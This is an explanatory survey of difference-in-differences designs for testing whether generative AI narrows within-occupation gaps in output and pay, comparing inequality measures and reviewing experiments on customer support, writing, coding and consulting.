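# Testing whether AI narrows differences in output and pay within occupations: difference-in-differences designs

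## What does the test ask, and how does a difference-in-differences comparison work?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, write text and code, and many people now use them at work. Economists want to know which workers in the same job gain most from these tools. In several early studies, the least skilled workers improved more than the most skilled. If that pattern holds more widely, output, and perhaps pay, should become more equal among people who do the same work.

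After AI arrives, output and pay should become more equal among people doing the same AI-exposed task, relative to people doing less exposed tasks. The comparison is needed because minimum-wage rises, recessions, changes in hiring and other factors also affect the spread of output and pay. Someone who looked only at exposed work would attribute all of these effects to AI.

AI could either narrow or widen differences within an occupation, and *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) describes a theory for each outcome. In one, AI is an equalizer because learning brings large gains at first and smaller ones later, so people with little skill catch up. In the other, AI complements skill, so better workers gain more from it and the gap widens.

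### The terms

A *task* is a unit of work with its own output, such as answering a support ticket. An *occupation* is a bundle of tasks. A customer-support agent answers tickets, reports faults to engineers and trains new colleagues. AI might narrow the differences between agents in answering tickets but not in the other tasks, and employers usually pay for the whole bundle.

*AI exposure* is a score for how much of a task or occupation AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. *AI adoption* is actual use. A bookkeeper whose employer bans chatbots may have high exposure and no adoption. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, measures the two separately, using an exposure index for occupations and workers' own reports of use. Its statistical design relies on the expectation that exposed occupations take up AI disproportionately in countries where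 use is already common. The design uses exposure to help predict adoption, rather than as a substitute for it.

*Within-occupation dispersion* is how widely output or pay differs among people in the same occupation. One measure is the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If support agents answer 50 tickets a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the CV is 0.40. The units cancel, so a researcher can compare the CV of tickets with the CV of parcels.

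Output and pay need not move together. Two support agents on the same salary earn the same even if one answers twice as many tickets. The *pass-through* is the share of a change in workers' output differences that shows up in their pay differences. It may be close to zero where employers pay by grade or seniority.

### Gaps between occupations, and texts that look alike

Much research on AI and inequality concerns gaps between occupations or places. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), for example, compares average wages in neighborhoods with high and low exposure to AI and estimates a wage decline of about 13.1% linked to exposure. But average wages can fall by any amount while the spread within an occupation widens, narrows or stays the same. Suppose AI cut every programmer's pay by 10%. The pay gap between programmers and cleaners would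 shrink, but pay among programmers would be as unequal as before, with the same coefficient of variation (CV).

Other researchers study whether people who write with AI produce more similar work. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines this homogenization as reduced diversity across users' outputs, with essays growing more alike in their claims, themes, examples or phrasing. The evidence for it is fairly consistent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) recounts Doshi and Hauser's 2024 finding that readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative and enjoyable, but that these stories resembled each other more than unaided writers' stories did. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports the same trade-off across a population, where individual quality rises but collective diversity falls as more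 people adopt the same AI agent.

A study of text similarity cannot replace a study of how far workers differ in the quantity or quality of their output, because workers who produce similar text may still perform differently. Two support agents may send customers the same AI-drafted reply while one closes 60 tickets a day and the other 30. *Who Benefits from AI?* raises the possibility that skill gaps widen while ideas converge. An experiment on incentives also separates content from quality. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), AI users rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for technical quality. Their texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality, but comparisons among texts of similar quality indicated that weaker writing alone could not explain the added variety.

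### A two-by-two comparison of spread

*Difference-in-differences* (DiD) compares the change in one group with the change in another. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The earliest uses they know of were by the physicians Ignaz Semmelweis, in the 1840s, and John Snow, in 1855. Their running example is the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. They compare the change in death rates in 978 counties in states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 with the change in 1,222 counties in states that had not expanded it by 2019.

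The outcome there is an average, as in most DiD studies. The same group's *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025) explains that researchers can also use the method to study other features of a distribution, including measures of inequality. It gives the example of two labor market programs with very similar average effects on earnings, where a policymaker may prefer the one that does more for people at the bottom.

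In an invented example, support agents do a task that is highly exposed to AI, and warehouse parcel packers do a less exposed one. Before AI, the agents answer an average of 50 tickets a day, with a standard deviation of 20. Afterward, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 18. The packers average 100 parcels an hour in both periods, and their standard deviation falls from 30 to 28. The outcome for each group in each period is the coefficient of variation (CV).

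| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents (more exposed) | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Parcel packers (less exposed) | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Difference between the changes | | | **−0.08** |

With S for the measure of spread, the calculation is:

DiD = [S(exposed, after) − S(exposed, before)] − [S(comparison, after) − S(comparison, before)]

The packers' change serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the agents without AI. On that assumption, the agents' CV would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.38. It actually fell to 0.30, so the estimated effect of AI is a further reduction of 0.08.

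A before-and-after comparison of the agents alone gives −0.10, but that includes the drift that the packers also experienced. Comparing the two groups only after AI gives 0.30 for the agents and 0.28 for the packers, which could wrongly suggest that AI makes work more unequal. A DiD on average output would detect the 20% rise in tickets per agent but would not show which agents accounted for it.

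### How a different trend spoils the answer

Now suppose the warehouse had installed a conveyor belt that sets the pace for everyone, and the packers' CV had fallen from 0.30 to 0.20 as a result. Their change would be −0.10, the same as the agents', so the DiD would be zero even though AI had a real effect. If the warehouse had instead introduced a bonus that led its fastest packers to work even faster, and the packers' CV had risen to 0.35, the DiD would be −0.15, almost twice the true effect.

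The problem can also arise in the exposed group. For example, the support company may already have been rolling out standard reply templates that alone would have lowered the agents' CV from 0.40 to 0.30. In that case, the table would still show −0.08 even though AI had no effect on the spread.

What rules these cases out is the assumption of *parallel trends*: without AI, the spread would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If S⁰ is the spread that would have existed after AI's arrival had AI not arrived, the assumption is:

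S⁰(exposed, after) − S(exposed, before) = S⁰(comparison, after) − S(comparison, before)

Nobody can observe S⁰ for the exposed group, so nobody can check this equation directly. The equation does allow the two groups to start from different levels. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain that in the standard case fixed differences between the groups cancel out, and only differences that change over time bias the estimate. Agents may be more unequal than packers to begin with, provided that this difference in inequality would have stayed the same without AI.

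The parallel trends assumption has to hold for the spread of output or pay. Parallel trends in the average are neither enough nor necessary. Schindl, Fry and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Parallel Trends as a Spectrum*. They describe a distribution by its L-moments, the first of which is the mean and the second a measure of dispersion. For output, the second L-moment is half the average gap between two workers drawn at random. To estimate a treatment's effect on it, a researcher needs parallel trends only in that L-moment, not in the mean or the shape of the tails.

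The assumption may also hold for one measure of spread but not another. If everyone in both groups gets a 10% raise and AI has no effect, the CV stays the same in each group, and a DiD on the CV correctly gives zero. But if the standard deviation of annual pay was $10,000 among agents and $20,000 among packers, the raise increases it to $11,000 and $22,000. A DiD on the standard deviation then shows a narrowing of $1,000 that AI did not cause.

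Roth and colleagues add a condition that researchers often leave unstated, called *no anticipation*, which requires that the treatment have no effect before it begins. If the support company stopped hiring beginners a year ahead of its AI rollout, the "before" figure would already include part of the effect. The standard setup also assumes no spillovers from one group to the other, such as displaced agents taking jobs as packers.

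AI also differs from the Medicaid example because hardly any work is completely out of its reach. If AI also narrowed the packers' spread by 0.01, then only 0.01 of their decline was ordinary drift, and the true effect on the agents was −0.09, which the table would understate. When the comparison group is less exposed rather than untouched, DiD measures the difference between the effects on the two groups.

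### From two periods to an event study

A researcher with several years of data can run an *event study*, which repeats the comparison for each year. The researcher picks one year just before the shock as the base and estimates a separate DiD for every other year relative to it. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* uses 2022 as its base year, with average wages as the outcome. Estimates near zero for the years before the base suggest that the groups' outcomes had been moving together.

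The next table gives two invented event studies of the CV for agents and packers. Both end at the −0.08 of the earlier example.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (base) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap before AI | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Gap already closing | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

The first row shows little change until 2023, and AI is a plausible cause of the break. In the second row, the agents' spread had been falling toward the packers' by 0.04 a year since 2019 and kept falling at that rate. A researcher with data only for 2022 and 2024 could not tell these two histories apart.

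A flat line before the shock is still weaker evidence than it looks. Roth and colleagues point out that tests for earlier differences in trend often have low power, so they frequently miss differences that exist. Researchers who go ahead only when the test finds no difference also introduce bias, because some of those results are due to chance. A flat line also can't rule out a new disturbance that arrives in the same year as AI.

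### Who proposed the test

Meng and Chen proposed a test of this kind for AI in a March 2026 preprint, *When AI Levels the Playing Field*. The preprint sets out a chain of argument that starts with AI narrowing differences in performance on a task and ends with profits concentrating in a few firms. For each link, Meng and Chen list the existing evidence, the data a credible test would need and the result to look for. For the first link, they propose a DiD on within-occupation variance, using wages or outputs for individual tasks from before and after AI. The CV should fall for highly exposed tasks. They call this narrowing "homogenization", a word that researchers on writing use for similarity of content.

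In their calibrated model, the CV of pay within occupations falls by 21%, about the same as the drop from 0.38 to 0.30 in the example above. The 21% figure comes from fitting the model to published results and is not an observed change in pay.

The entry for the first link mixes tasks and occupations, which causes most of the practical difficulty. The prediction concerns a single task, on which AI adds a similar amount to everyone's output, but public wage statistics cover whole occupations. Meng and Chen sketch an event study that could use these statistics. It would follow US occupations from 2015 to 2028, count exposed occupations as treated from 2023, and use the logarithm of the *90/10 ratio* (the 90th-percentile wage divided by the 10th) as the outcome. However, it would measure pay for a bundle of tasks, and exposure to AI rather than adoption. For a causal test, they ask for records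 of actual AI use by firms or workers, and for pay data that link employees to their employers.

They also ran simple regressions of occupational pay spread on AI exposure and found no narrowing tied to AI. They attributed this to the mismatch between tasks and occupations, the short period and the lack of adoption data. They may be right, but the regressions would look similar if AI had no effect on the spread of pay. They concluded that credible tests need within-occupation, within-task data "that do not yet exist at scale."

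In late 2026, Meng and Chen replaced the preprint with a different paper under the same online entry. The December 1 version, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, covers hiring and separations among young workers. The proposal for a DiD on dispersion is in the earlier version.

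## When would AI narrow the spread of output, and which measure of spread would show it?

The prediction that AI narrows gaps between workers rests on an assumption about how it enters their work, namely that it adds the same amount to everyone's output. Chen and Meng build the theory behind their proposed test on it. In their model, when AI can help with a task, a worker's output is:

output = h × φ + α × A

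Here h is the worker's skill, φ (phi) is how much skill counts in the task, A is the AI's capability, and α (alpha) is how useful AI is for the task. Skill does not appear in the second term. Chen and Meng justify this by assuming that AI writes a draft and the worker edits it. A novice and an expert who use the same system get equally good drafts on average, so the expert's advantage comes only from editing.

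Adding the same amount to every output moves the whole distribution up without stretching it. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of skill, the variance of output is φ²σ² with or without AI. The mean rises from φμ to φμ + αA. Let r stand for AI's contribution as a fraction of mean human output, so that r = αA/(φμ). Then:

CV after = φσ / (φμ + αA) = CV before × 1/(1 + r)

With r = 0.526, the value in Chen and Meng's calibration, the CV falls to 1/1.526 of its old value, a drop of about 34.5%. The whole drop comes from the rise in average output, because the gaps between workers stay the same size in units of output.

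### Three workers, three kinds of help

Suppose three workers produce 6, 10 and 14 units a day. Their CV is about 0.33, a realistic spread. Excluding sales jobs, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, put the standard deviation of output at about 19% of the mean in simple jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in complex jobs.

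The table gives five measures of spread for these three workers before AI and after each of three kinds of AI help. The workers make up the whole workforce in this example, so the variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by three, and the 90/10 ratio is the best worker's output divided by the weakest's.

| | Outputs | Mean | Variance | CV | Log variance | 90/10 ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
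| Before AI | 6, 10, 14 | 10 | 10.7 | 0.33 | 0.121 | 2.33 | 0.18 |
| AI adds 4 units for everyone | 10, 14, 18 | 14 | 10.7 | 0.23 | 0.058 | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| AI raises everyone by 40% | 8.4, 14, 19.6 | 14 | 20.9 | 0.33 | 0.121 | 2.33 | 0.18 |
| AI guarantees a minimum of 10 | 10, 10, 14 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 1.40 | 0.08 |

Adding 4 units to each worker's output corresponds to the additive model with r = 0.4. Output rises by 67% for the weakest worker, 40% for the middle one and 29% for the strongest. Raising everyone's output by 40% gives the same average of 14 but widens the absolute gaps between workers by 40%. The variance nearly doubles, while all four relative measures do not change.

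In the last row, AI can do 10 units' worth of work by itself, so nobody falls below 10. Chen and Meng describe their additive term as a common "floor", but a minimum standard, unlike an equal addition, gives the strongest worker no gain. In the customer-support study on which they rely most, the weakest fifth of agents improved by 35% and the strongest fifth by almost nothing. Chen and Meng call this the signature of an additive technology, but it fits a minimum standard better. If an equal addition raised the weakest agents' output by 35%, it would still raise the output of agents twice as productive by 17.5%.

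*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) describes routine work in a way that resembles the minimum-standard case. AI supplies a competent level of performance, novices rise toward it, and experts already perform at that level. Both mechanisms lower the coefficient of variation (CV), but only the minimum standard also lowers the variance.

The additive model also assumes that everyone uses AI. If only the strongest of the three workers adopts it and gains 4 units, the outputs become 6, 10 and 18, and the CV rises from 0.33 to 0.44. If only the weakest adopts it, the result is the same as in the minimum-standard row.

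### Why raw variance can give the wrong answer

Real tools may add a fixed amount to everyone's output and also make skilled work faster. Suppose AI raises each worker's output by 20% and then adds 2 units. The outputs become 9.2, 14 and 18.8. The mean is again 14 and the CV falls to 0.28, as the theory predicts, but the variance rises by 44%. A researcher who ran a DiD on variance would conclude that AI had widened the spread.

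Chen and Meng predict a fall in the coefficient of variation (CV), but their proposed test compares variances. Under their own equation, comparing variances would show no effect even if their theory were exactly right.

Variance is still a legitimate measure of absolute differences. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, sets out two rival principles. Under scale independence, which the CV and the Gini coefficient satisfy, inequality stays the same when everyone's income doubles. Under translation independence, which the variance satisfies, it stays the same when everyone gets an extra dollar. Economists have not always agreed on which is right. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, recount that Hugh Dalton, writing in 1920, thought equal additions to income reduced inequality and proportional additions increased it.

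The prediction about AI concerns the relative gap in output between workers, so a test of it needs a relative measure. The absolute gap is useful to a manager who needs to know how many more parcels the fastest packer will handle than the slowest.

### Which workers each measure responds to

All four relative measures agree in the table because each kind of help there is simple. They can disagree when AI helps some parts of the workforce and not others. Suppose the weakest worker cannot tell good AI output from bad and the strongest does not need it, so only the middle worker gains 4 units. The outputs become 6, 14 and 14, and the measures then give three different answers:

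| | Before AI | After AI | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | 0.327 | 0.333 | Slightly wider |
| Log variance | 0.121 | 0.160 | Wider |
| 90/10 ratio | 2.33 | 2.33 | No change |
| Gini | 0.178 | 0.157 | Narrower |

The CV squares each worker's distance from the mean, so a few exceptionally productive people can dominate it. Half the squared CV is the member of the generalized entropy family of measures with a parameter of 2. The parameter sets which part of the distribution affects the measure most. *Role of Age and Education as the Determinant of Income Inequality*, a study of Polish incomes, explains that a high positive parameter makes the measure respond more to the top and a negative one makes it respond more to the bottom. A value of 2 is toward the top-sensitive end. If AI raises the output of many weak programmers but raises that of a few top programmers far more, the CV could rise.

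Log variance is most sensitive to differences among workers with low output, because logarithms magnify differences between small numbers. Going from two closed tickets a day to one changes a worker's log output as much as going from 200 to 100. Log variance also cannot include workers who produce nothing, since zero has no logarithm, and dropping them would remove some of the people whom AI might help most.

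Log variance can also violate the *transfers principle*, accepted by most economists, under which moving income from a richer person to a poorer one, without swapping their places, reduces inequality. The CV and the Gini obey this principle. Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with $1 each and a tenth with $1 million. If the millionaire gives half the money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the (base-10) logs rises from 1.80 to 2.28, even though inequality has fallen under the principle. Ok and Foster (1997), in *Lorenz Dominance and the Variance of Logarithms*, found that the disagreement can be extremely large and that its likelihood is "far from negligible," although some economists had regarded such cases as curiosities. The problem disappears when incomes follow a lognormal distribution, a common approximation.

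The 90/10 ratio depends only on the 10th and 90th percentiles. *Harnessing the Fifth Element of Distributional Statistics for Psychological Science* notes that tail ratios in general ignore the middle of the distribution. If AI raises output only among workers between the 15th and 40th percentiles, for example, the 90/10 ratio does not move. It also misses how far the top and bottom tenths stretch. However, a few extreme values cannot distort it, and published wage tables often contain the percentiles needed to calculate it.

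The Gini coefficient is the average absolute gap between two workers drawn at random, divided by twice the mean. When a small transfer leaves everyone's rank unchanged, its effect on the Gini depends on how many ranks separate the giver from the receiver, so a transfer from the top to the bottom has the largest effect. An extra amount for one person also changes the Gini more if that person is near either end. Many economists describe the Gini as most sensitive to the middle of the distribution, which Gastwirth disputes in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*. The traditional view has some basis, because a given income gap spans more ranks where people are crowded together.

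Gastwirth also calculates that if the Gini starts at 0.30, a small gain for any one worker below about the 65th percentile lowers it. AI could therefore help workers who are somewhat above average and still lower the Gini.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Schwartz and Winship compared measures on income data for 12 countries from around 1950. India was the second most unequal country by the CV and the third most equal by the standard deviation of logs. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.15.

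Comparing *Lorenz curves* from before and after AI avoids much of the problem. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total output that the weakest 10%, 20% and so on of workers produce. If the new curve lies above the old one at every point, every scale-independent measure that obeys the transfers principle will show a narrowing. If everyone's output rises by 4 units, the weakest worker's share rises from 20% to 24% and the combined share of the weakest two from 53% to 57%, so the CV and the Gini must both fall. If only the middle worker gains, the weakest worker's share drops to 18% while the share of the weakest two rises to 59%. The curves then cross, and whether the spread has narrowed depends on the measure. Crossings are common in practice. In the data that Schwartz and Winship used, the curves crossed for 50 of the 66 pairs of countries.

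The CV is the natural main outcome for a test of the additive model because the formula gives its exact change. A bottom-sensitive measure and the Lorenz curves are worth adding because nobody yet knows whether AI's help is additive.

### When AI widens the gaps

A general result covering all these cases uses the ratio of each worker's output with AI to the same worker's output without it. Provided that AI does not change how workers rank by output, relative inequality falls if this ratio falls steadily from the weakest worker to the strongest, and rises if the ratio rises steadily. *The theorem of Fellman and Jakobsson* (Egghe, 2009) proves the underlying theorem, which dates from 1976 and concerns Lorenz curves. Economists know it best from taxation. *Inequality reducing properties* (Le Breton, Moyes and Trannoy, 1996) cites a version in which a tax reduces inequality if the average tax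 rate does not fall as income rises.

In the example of an equal addition, the ratios are 1.67, 1.40 and 1.29, so relative inequality falls. When the ratio falls steadily from the least to the most productive worker, the percentage gap between every pair of workers shrinks, so log variance and the 90/10 ratio fall too.

The partly multiplicative case is a useful application. Chen and Meng extend their equation to:

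output = h × φ × (1 + βA) + αA

The new term, βA, is the percentage by which AI boosts each worker's own output. They state that the CV falls only if the additive part is large enough relative to the multiplicative part, and calculate that narrowing survives until β reaches about 1.10. But their equation implies no such limit. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives:

CV after = CV before × 1/(1 + r/(1 + βA))

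The fraction is below 1 whenever r is positive. A larger β weakens the narrowing but cannot reverse it, because boosting everyone's output by the same percentage leaves relative gaps unchanged. A positive β does reverse the direction in which the raw variance changes.

The CV rises only if AI helps stronger workers by a larger percentage. This can happen if using AI takes a fixed amount off everyone's output. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's own output by 1.7, but checking its work reduces everyone's output by 3 units. Outputs of 6, 10 and 14 become 7.2, 14 and 20.8. The weakest worker gains 20%, the strongest gains 49%, and the CV rises from 0.33 to 0.40. More generally, if AI turns an output x into m × x + c, with m positive and the average still above zero, the CV falls when c is positive and rises when c is negative. The variance rises whenever m is above 1, whatever c is.

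Chen and Meng also consider a production function in which skill and AI can be substitutes or complements. As AI improves, the CV falls if they are substitutes and rises if they are complements. The standard Cobb–Douglas function lies between these cases, and under it a worker with 10% more skill keeps the same percentage lead in output however good the AI becomes. They regard substitution as the relevant case for generative tasks such as drafting, and calculate that the CV falls by 33% to 41%. Their examples of complements are difficult medical diagnosis, complex legal strategy and software architecture design, where AI may extend an experienced person's judgment without replacing it.

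An puts the boundary in a similar place but questions the assumption that everyone receives the same draft. Experts know what to ask for, notice errors and steer the system toward a better answer, while a novice's vague request can lead to unproductive responses. If so, AI's contribution depends on the user's skill even before editing starts. The evidence for this part of An's argument is thin. It comes from informal observation of roughly 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company and indirect support from other research, and An presents it as a source of hypotheses.

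AI may also change people's skills. In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), highly skilled people check AI's output and extend their advantage, while less skilled people rely on it too much and lose skill. Once AI is proficient enough, the population can, under certain conditions, settle into separate groups of high and low skill. A study that covered only the first months after a rollout could find a narrowing that later reversed.

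### Why a mixed occupation has no predicted sign

Most occupations contain both kinds of task. In an invented example, two lawyers handle housing-discrimination cases with the same AI tool. It helps the junior associate match the senior attorney at formatting complaints and retrieving cited cases. But the senior attorney notices that the tool's template uses a legal theory that the local courts do not favor and omits an exemption, while the associate uses the template unchanged. AI therefore narrows the gap between them in paperwork but widens it in strategy.

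Whether AI narrows the spread of total output can depend on how a job divides between routine and judgment tasks. Suppose that AI adds 4 units to each of the three workers' output on routine tasks, and that on judgment tasks it multiplies output by 1.7 and then subtracts 3 units. Assume also that the same person is strongest at both and that a unit is worth the same in either. The CV of total output then falls if routine tasks make up more than three-sevenths of the job (about 43%) and rises if they make up less. At exactly three-sevenths it stays the same, even though AI changes the CV within each type of task.

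The break-even share depends on how much AI helps with each task and on whether the same people excel at both. An occupation's exposure score measures neither. The spread of output could therefore narrow in one occupation and widen in another that is equally exposed, and an average change of zero across many occupations would not show that AI had no effect within tasks.

Chen and Meng accept that the sign for an occupation depends on its mix of tasks. To get from tasks to pay, their calibration nevertheless assumes that AI adds to output in half of an occupation's tasks and leaves the rest alone. It contains no tasks on which AI widens gaps, so the spread has to fall. The ratio of the new CV of wages to the old one is then:

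1/(1 + 0.5 × 0.526) = 0.79

This is the source of Chen and Meng's calibrated 21% fall in within-occupation wage dispersion. They chose the model's five free parameters so that its results came close to six published or assumed figures. One of those figures was a 35% fall in the CV of output within a task, so the model's 34.5% fall largely reproduces that target.

The target is uncertain. Chen and Meng base it partly on a reduction of about 40% that they attribute to Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment with ChatGPT on professional writing. In the experiment's abstract, 40% is the reduction in time spent on the tasks. The abstract also reports that inequality between workers decreased, but gives no figure.

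Chen and Meng give a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.85 for the wage ratio and describe the effect as robustly identified. The interval reflects uncertainty about r, which ranges from 0.355 to 0.744, and putting those two values into the formula above gives both ends of the interval. The interval does not account for the possibility that AI complements skill, that it affects more or less than half of the tasks, or that employers do not adjust pay when differences in output shrink.

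### Lasting gaps and day-to-day variation

So far each worker has had a single, fixed level of output. In practice people have good and bad days, and some days bring harder tickets. If a researcher observes each worker on one day, the variance combines two things:

total variance = variance of workers' long-run averages + average variance of each worker around their own average

Suppose the three workers average 6, 10 and 14 units, and each one's output varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is 10.7 + 9 = 19.7, and the CV of a single day's output is 0.44. If AI makes each worker's output steadier, halving the daily standard deviation to 1.5 without changing anyone's average, the CV falls to 0.36 even though the weakest worker is still just as far behind the others.

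A different AI tool might leave daily variation unchanged but bring the averages closer together, to about 7.6, 10 and 12.4. The CV of a single day's output would again be 0.36. A researcher with data from only one day before AI and one day after could not distinguish these two cases. AI could also make daily output more erratic if it handles some tickets well and fails on others, and this could hide a narrowing of the lasting gaps.

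Repeated observations of the same workers make it possible to separate lasting differences between them from daily variation. If one day's luck does not carry over to the next, the covariance across workers between output on two different days estimates the variance of their long-run averages. In the example, this covariance is 10.7 before AI, still 10.7 if AI only smooths out bad days, and about 3.9 if AI brings the averages together. Averaging each worker's output over many days also removes most of the daily variation.

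When supervisors or others score quality, part of the variation in scores comes from rating error and not from the work. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis of job performance ratings, distinguishes the stability of performance from the reliability of the ratings. If scoring becomes more consistent at the same time as an AI rollout, the measured spread could shrink even if nobody's work changed.

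Daily variation can also make weak workers appear to catch up. MIT News reports that participants in the writing experiment who got lower grades on their first task benefited more from ChatGPT on the second. Some people with low first grades were having a bad day and would have improved anyway, which is called regression to the mean. Noy and Zhang could separate this effect from AI's because they had a randomly assigned group without ChatGPT. A company that ranks its staff by last month's output and then sees the lowest-ranked improve after an AI rollout has no comparison group with which to separate the two effects.

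An employer who sets annual salaries mostly rewards lasting differences in output, so a tool that only helps workers on their bad days may have little effect on the spread of salaries. Where workers are paid by the piece, the same tool would make each person's daily earnings steadier.

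## What have experiments found about AI and gaps between workers?

Most experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, but few measured the spread of output. Researchers usually group people by past performance, experience or education and compare the groups' average gains, which does not show whether people within each group moved closer together or further apart.

### Early results from support, writing, coding and consulting

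Chen and Meng's main evidence on customer support comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which uses data on 5,172 agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents a tool, built on an early OpenAI language model called GPT-3, that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents got the tool at different times, and the company did not assign it at random. According to a 2024 revision of the paper, the tool raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

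Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' who did not. In their chats, low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones, which may explain this. Some of the improvement lasted through software outages, when the tool made no suggestions, so agents had apparently learned from it.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports. A random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. Among those with ChatGPT, people who scored low on the first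 task gained one to two points on the second, while people who scored high kept their grades, and both finished about 10 minutes sooner.

Neither the abstract nor the main text of Noy and Zhang's paper gives a coefficient of variation for quality, so neither supports Chen and Meng's figure of 40%. Noy and Zhang's evidence on inequality is the link between each writer's grades on two tasks. Among writers without ChatGPT, those who scored one point higher on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second, on average, compared with 0.14 points among writers with ChatGPT. This weaker link could occur without any narrowing, if ChatGPT changed who did well but left the grades as spread out as before.

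Most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher on average than those of unedited ChatGPT output. This fits poorly with the additive model, in which better workers keep their lead by editing.

In 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. Less experienced programmers seemed to save more time, but that difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Chen and Meng also cite this experiment for a 50% compression of the gap between the top and bottom tenths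 of workers. Peng and colleagues report no such comparison, and a tenth of the 35 finishers in each group would be only three or four people.

In a study first circulated in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that consultants who had performed worse at the start improved by about 43% on tasks within the AI's abilities, compared with 17% for the top half. On tasks beyond its abilities, AI could make consultants' work worse. Cruces and colleagues also describe three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 software developers. An AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more among less experienced developers.

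### An experiment that measured the CV

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, reported the coefficient of variation. In July 2023 they gave three tasks to 1,041 working-age people in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked samples of its grading.

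| Task | CV without ChatGPT | CV with ChatGPT | Rise in average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a badly written email | 0.383 | 0.362 | 0.8 |
| Assess two opposing arguments | 0.356 | 0.415 | 0.4 |
| Answer questions about a complex text | 0.500 | 0.464 | 1.4 |

The coefficient of variation fell slightly on two tasks, though the fall on the email task was significant only at the 10% level. It rose clearly on the assessment task, which had no right answer. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that this task was harder to explain to ChatGPT, so people who were better at prompting got more out of it. Within broad occupational groups, the spread fell in most cases.

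Even where the CV fell, the absolute spread grew. The average grade for the complex text rose by 1.4 points on a scale that stops at 5, so the average without ChatGPT was at most about 3.6. Since the CV fell by only 7%, the standard deviation must have risen by at least a quarter. If everyone's grade had risen by 1.4 points, the standard deviation would have stayed the same and the CV would have fallen by more than a quarter. Part of the extra spread may come from people who were allowed to use ChatGPT but didn't.

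A CV of grades also needs more caution than a CV of tickets or parcels, because a five-point scale has no natural zero. Two answers graded 2 and 4 have a CV of 0.33. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the grades would be 1 and 3 and the CV would be 0.50.

ChatGPT did not significantly narrow the gaps between graduates and non-graduates, or between professionals and other workers. Each group gained about the same amount. Younger people gained more than older ones. Without ChatGPT, participants aged 35 or under had little or no advantage over those aged 51 and over, but with it they scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher.

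### Newer trials

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analyzed a larger, randomized test of AI in customer support. In early 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents an assistant built on its Qwen models, which diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Over four weeks, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

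When Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier ratings, the weaker agents' ratings rose and those of the top fifth fell. Customers of the top agents also came back more often with the same problem. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they tended to leave each chat for longer and reply more slowly. The gap in ratings therefore narrowed partly because the best agents did worse. A measure of spread alone would not distinguish this from a narrowing in which everyone improved.

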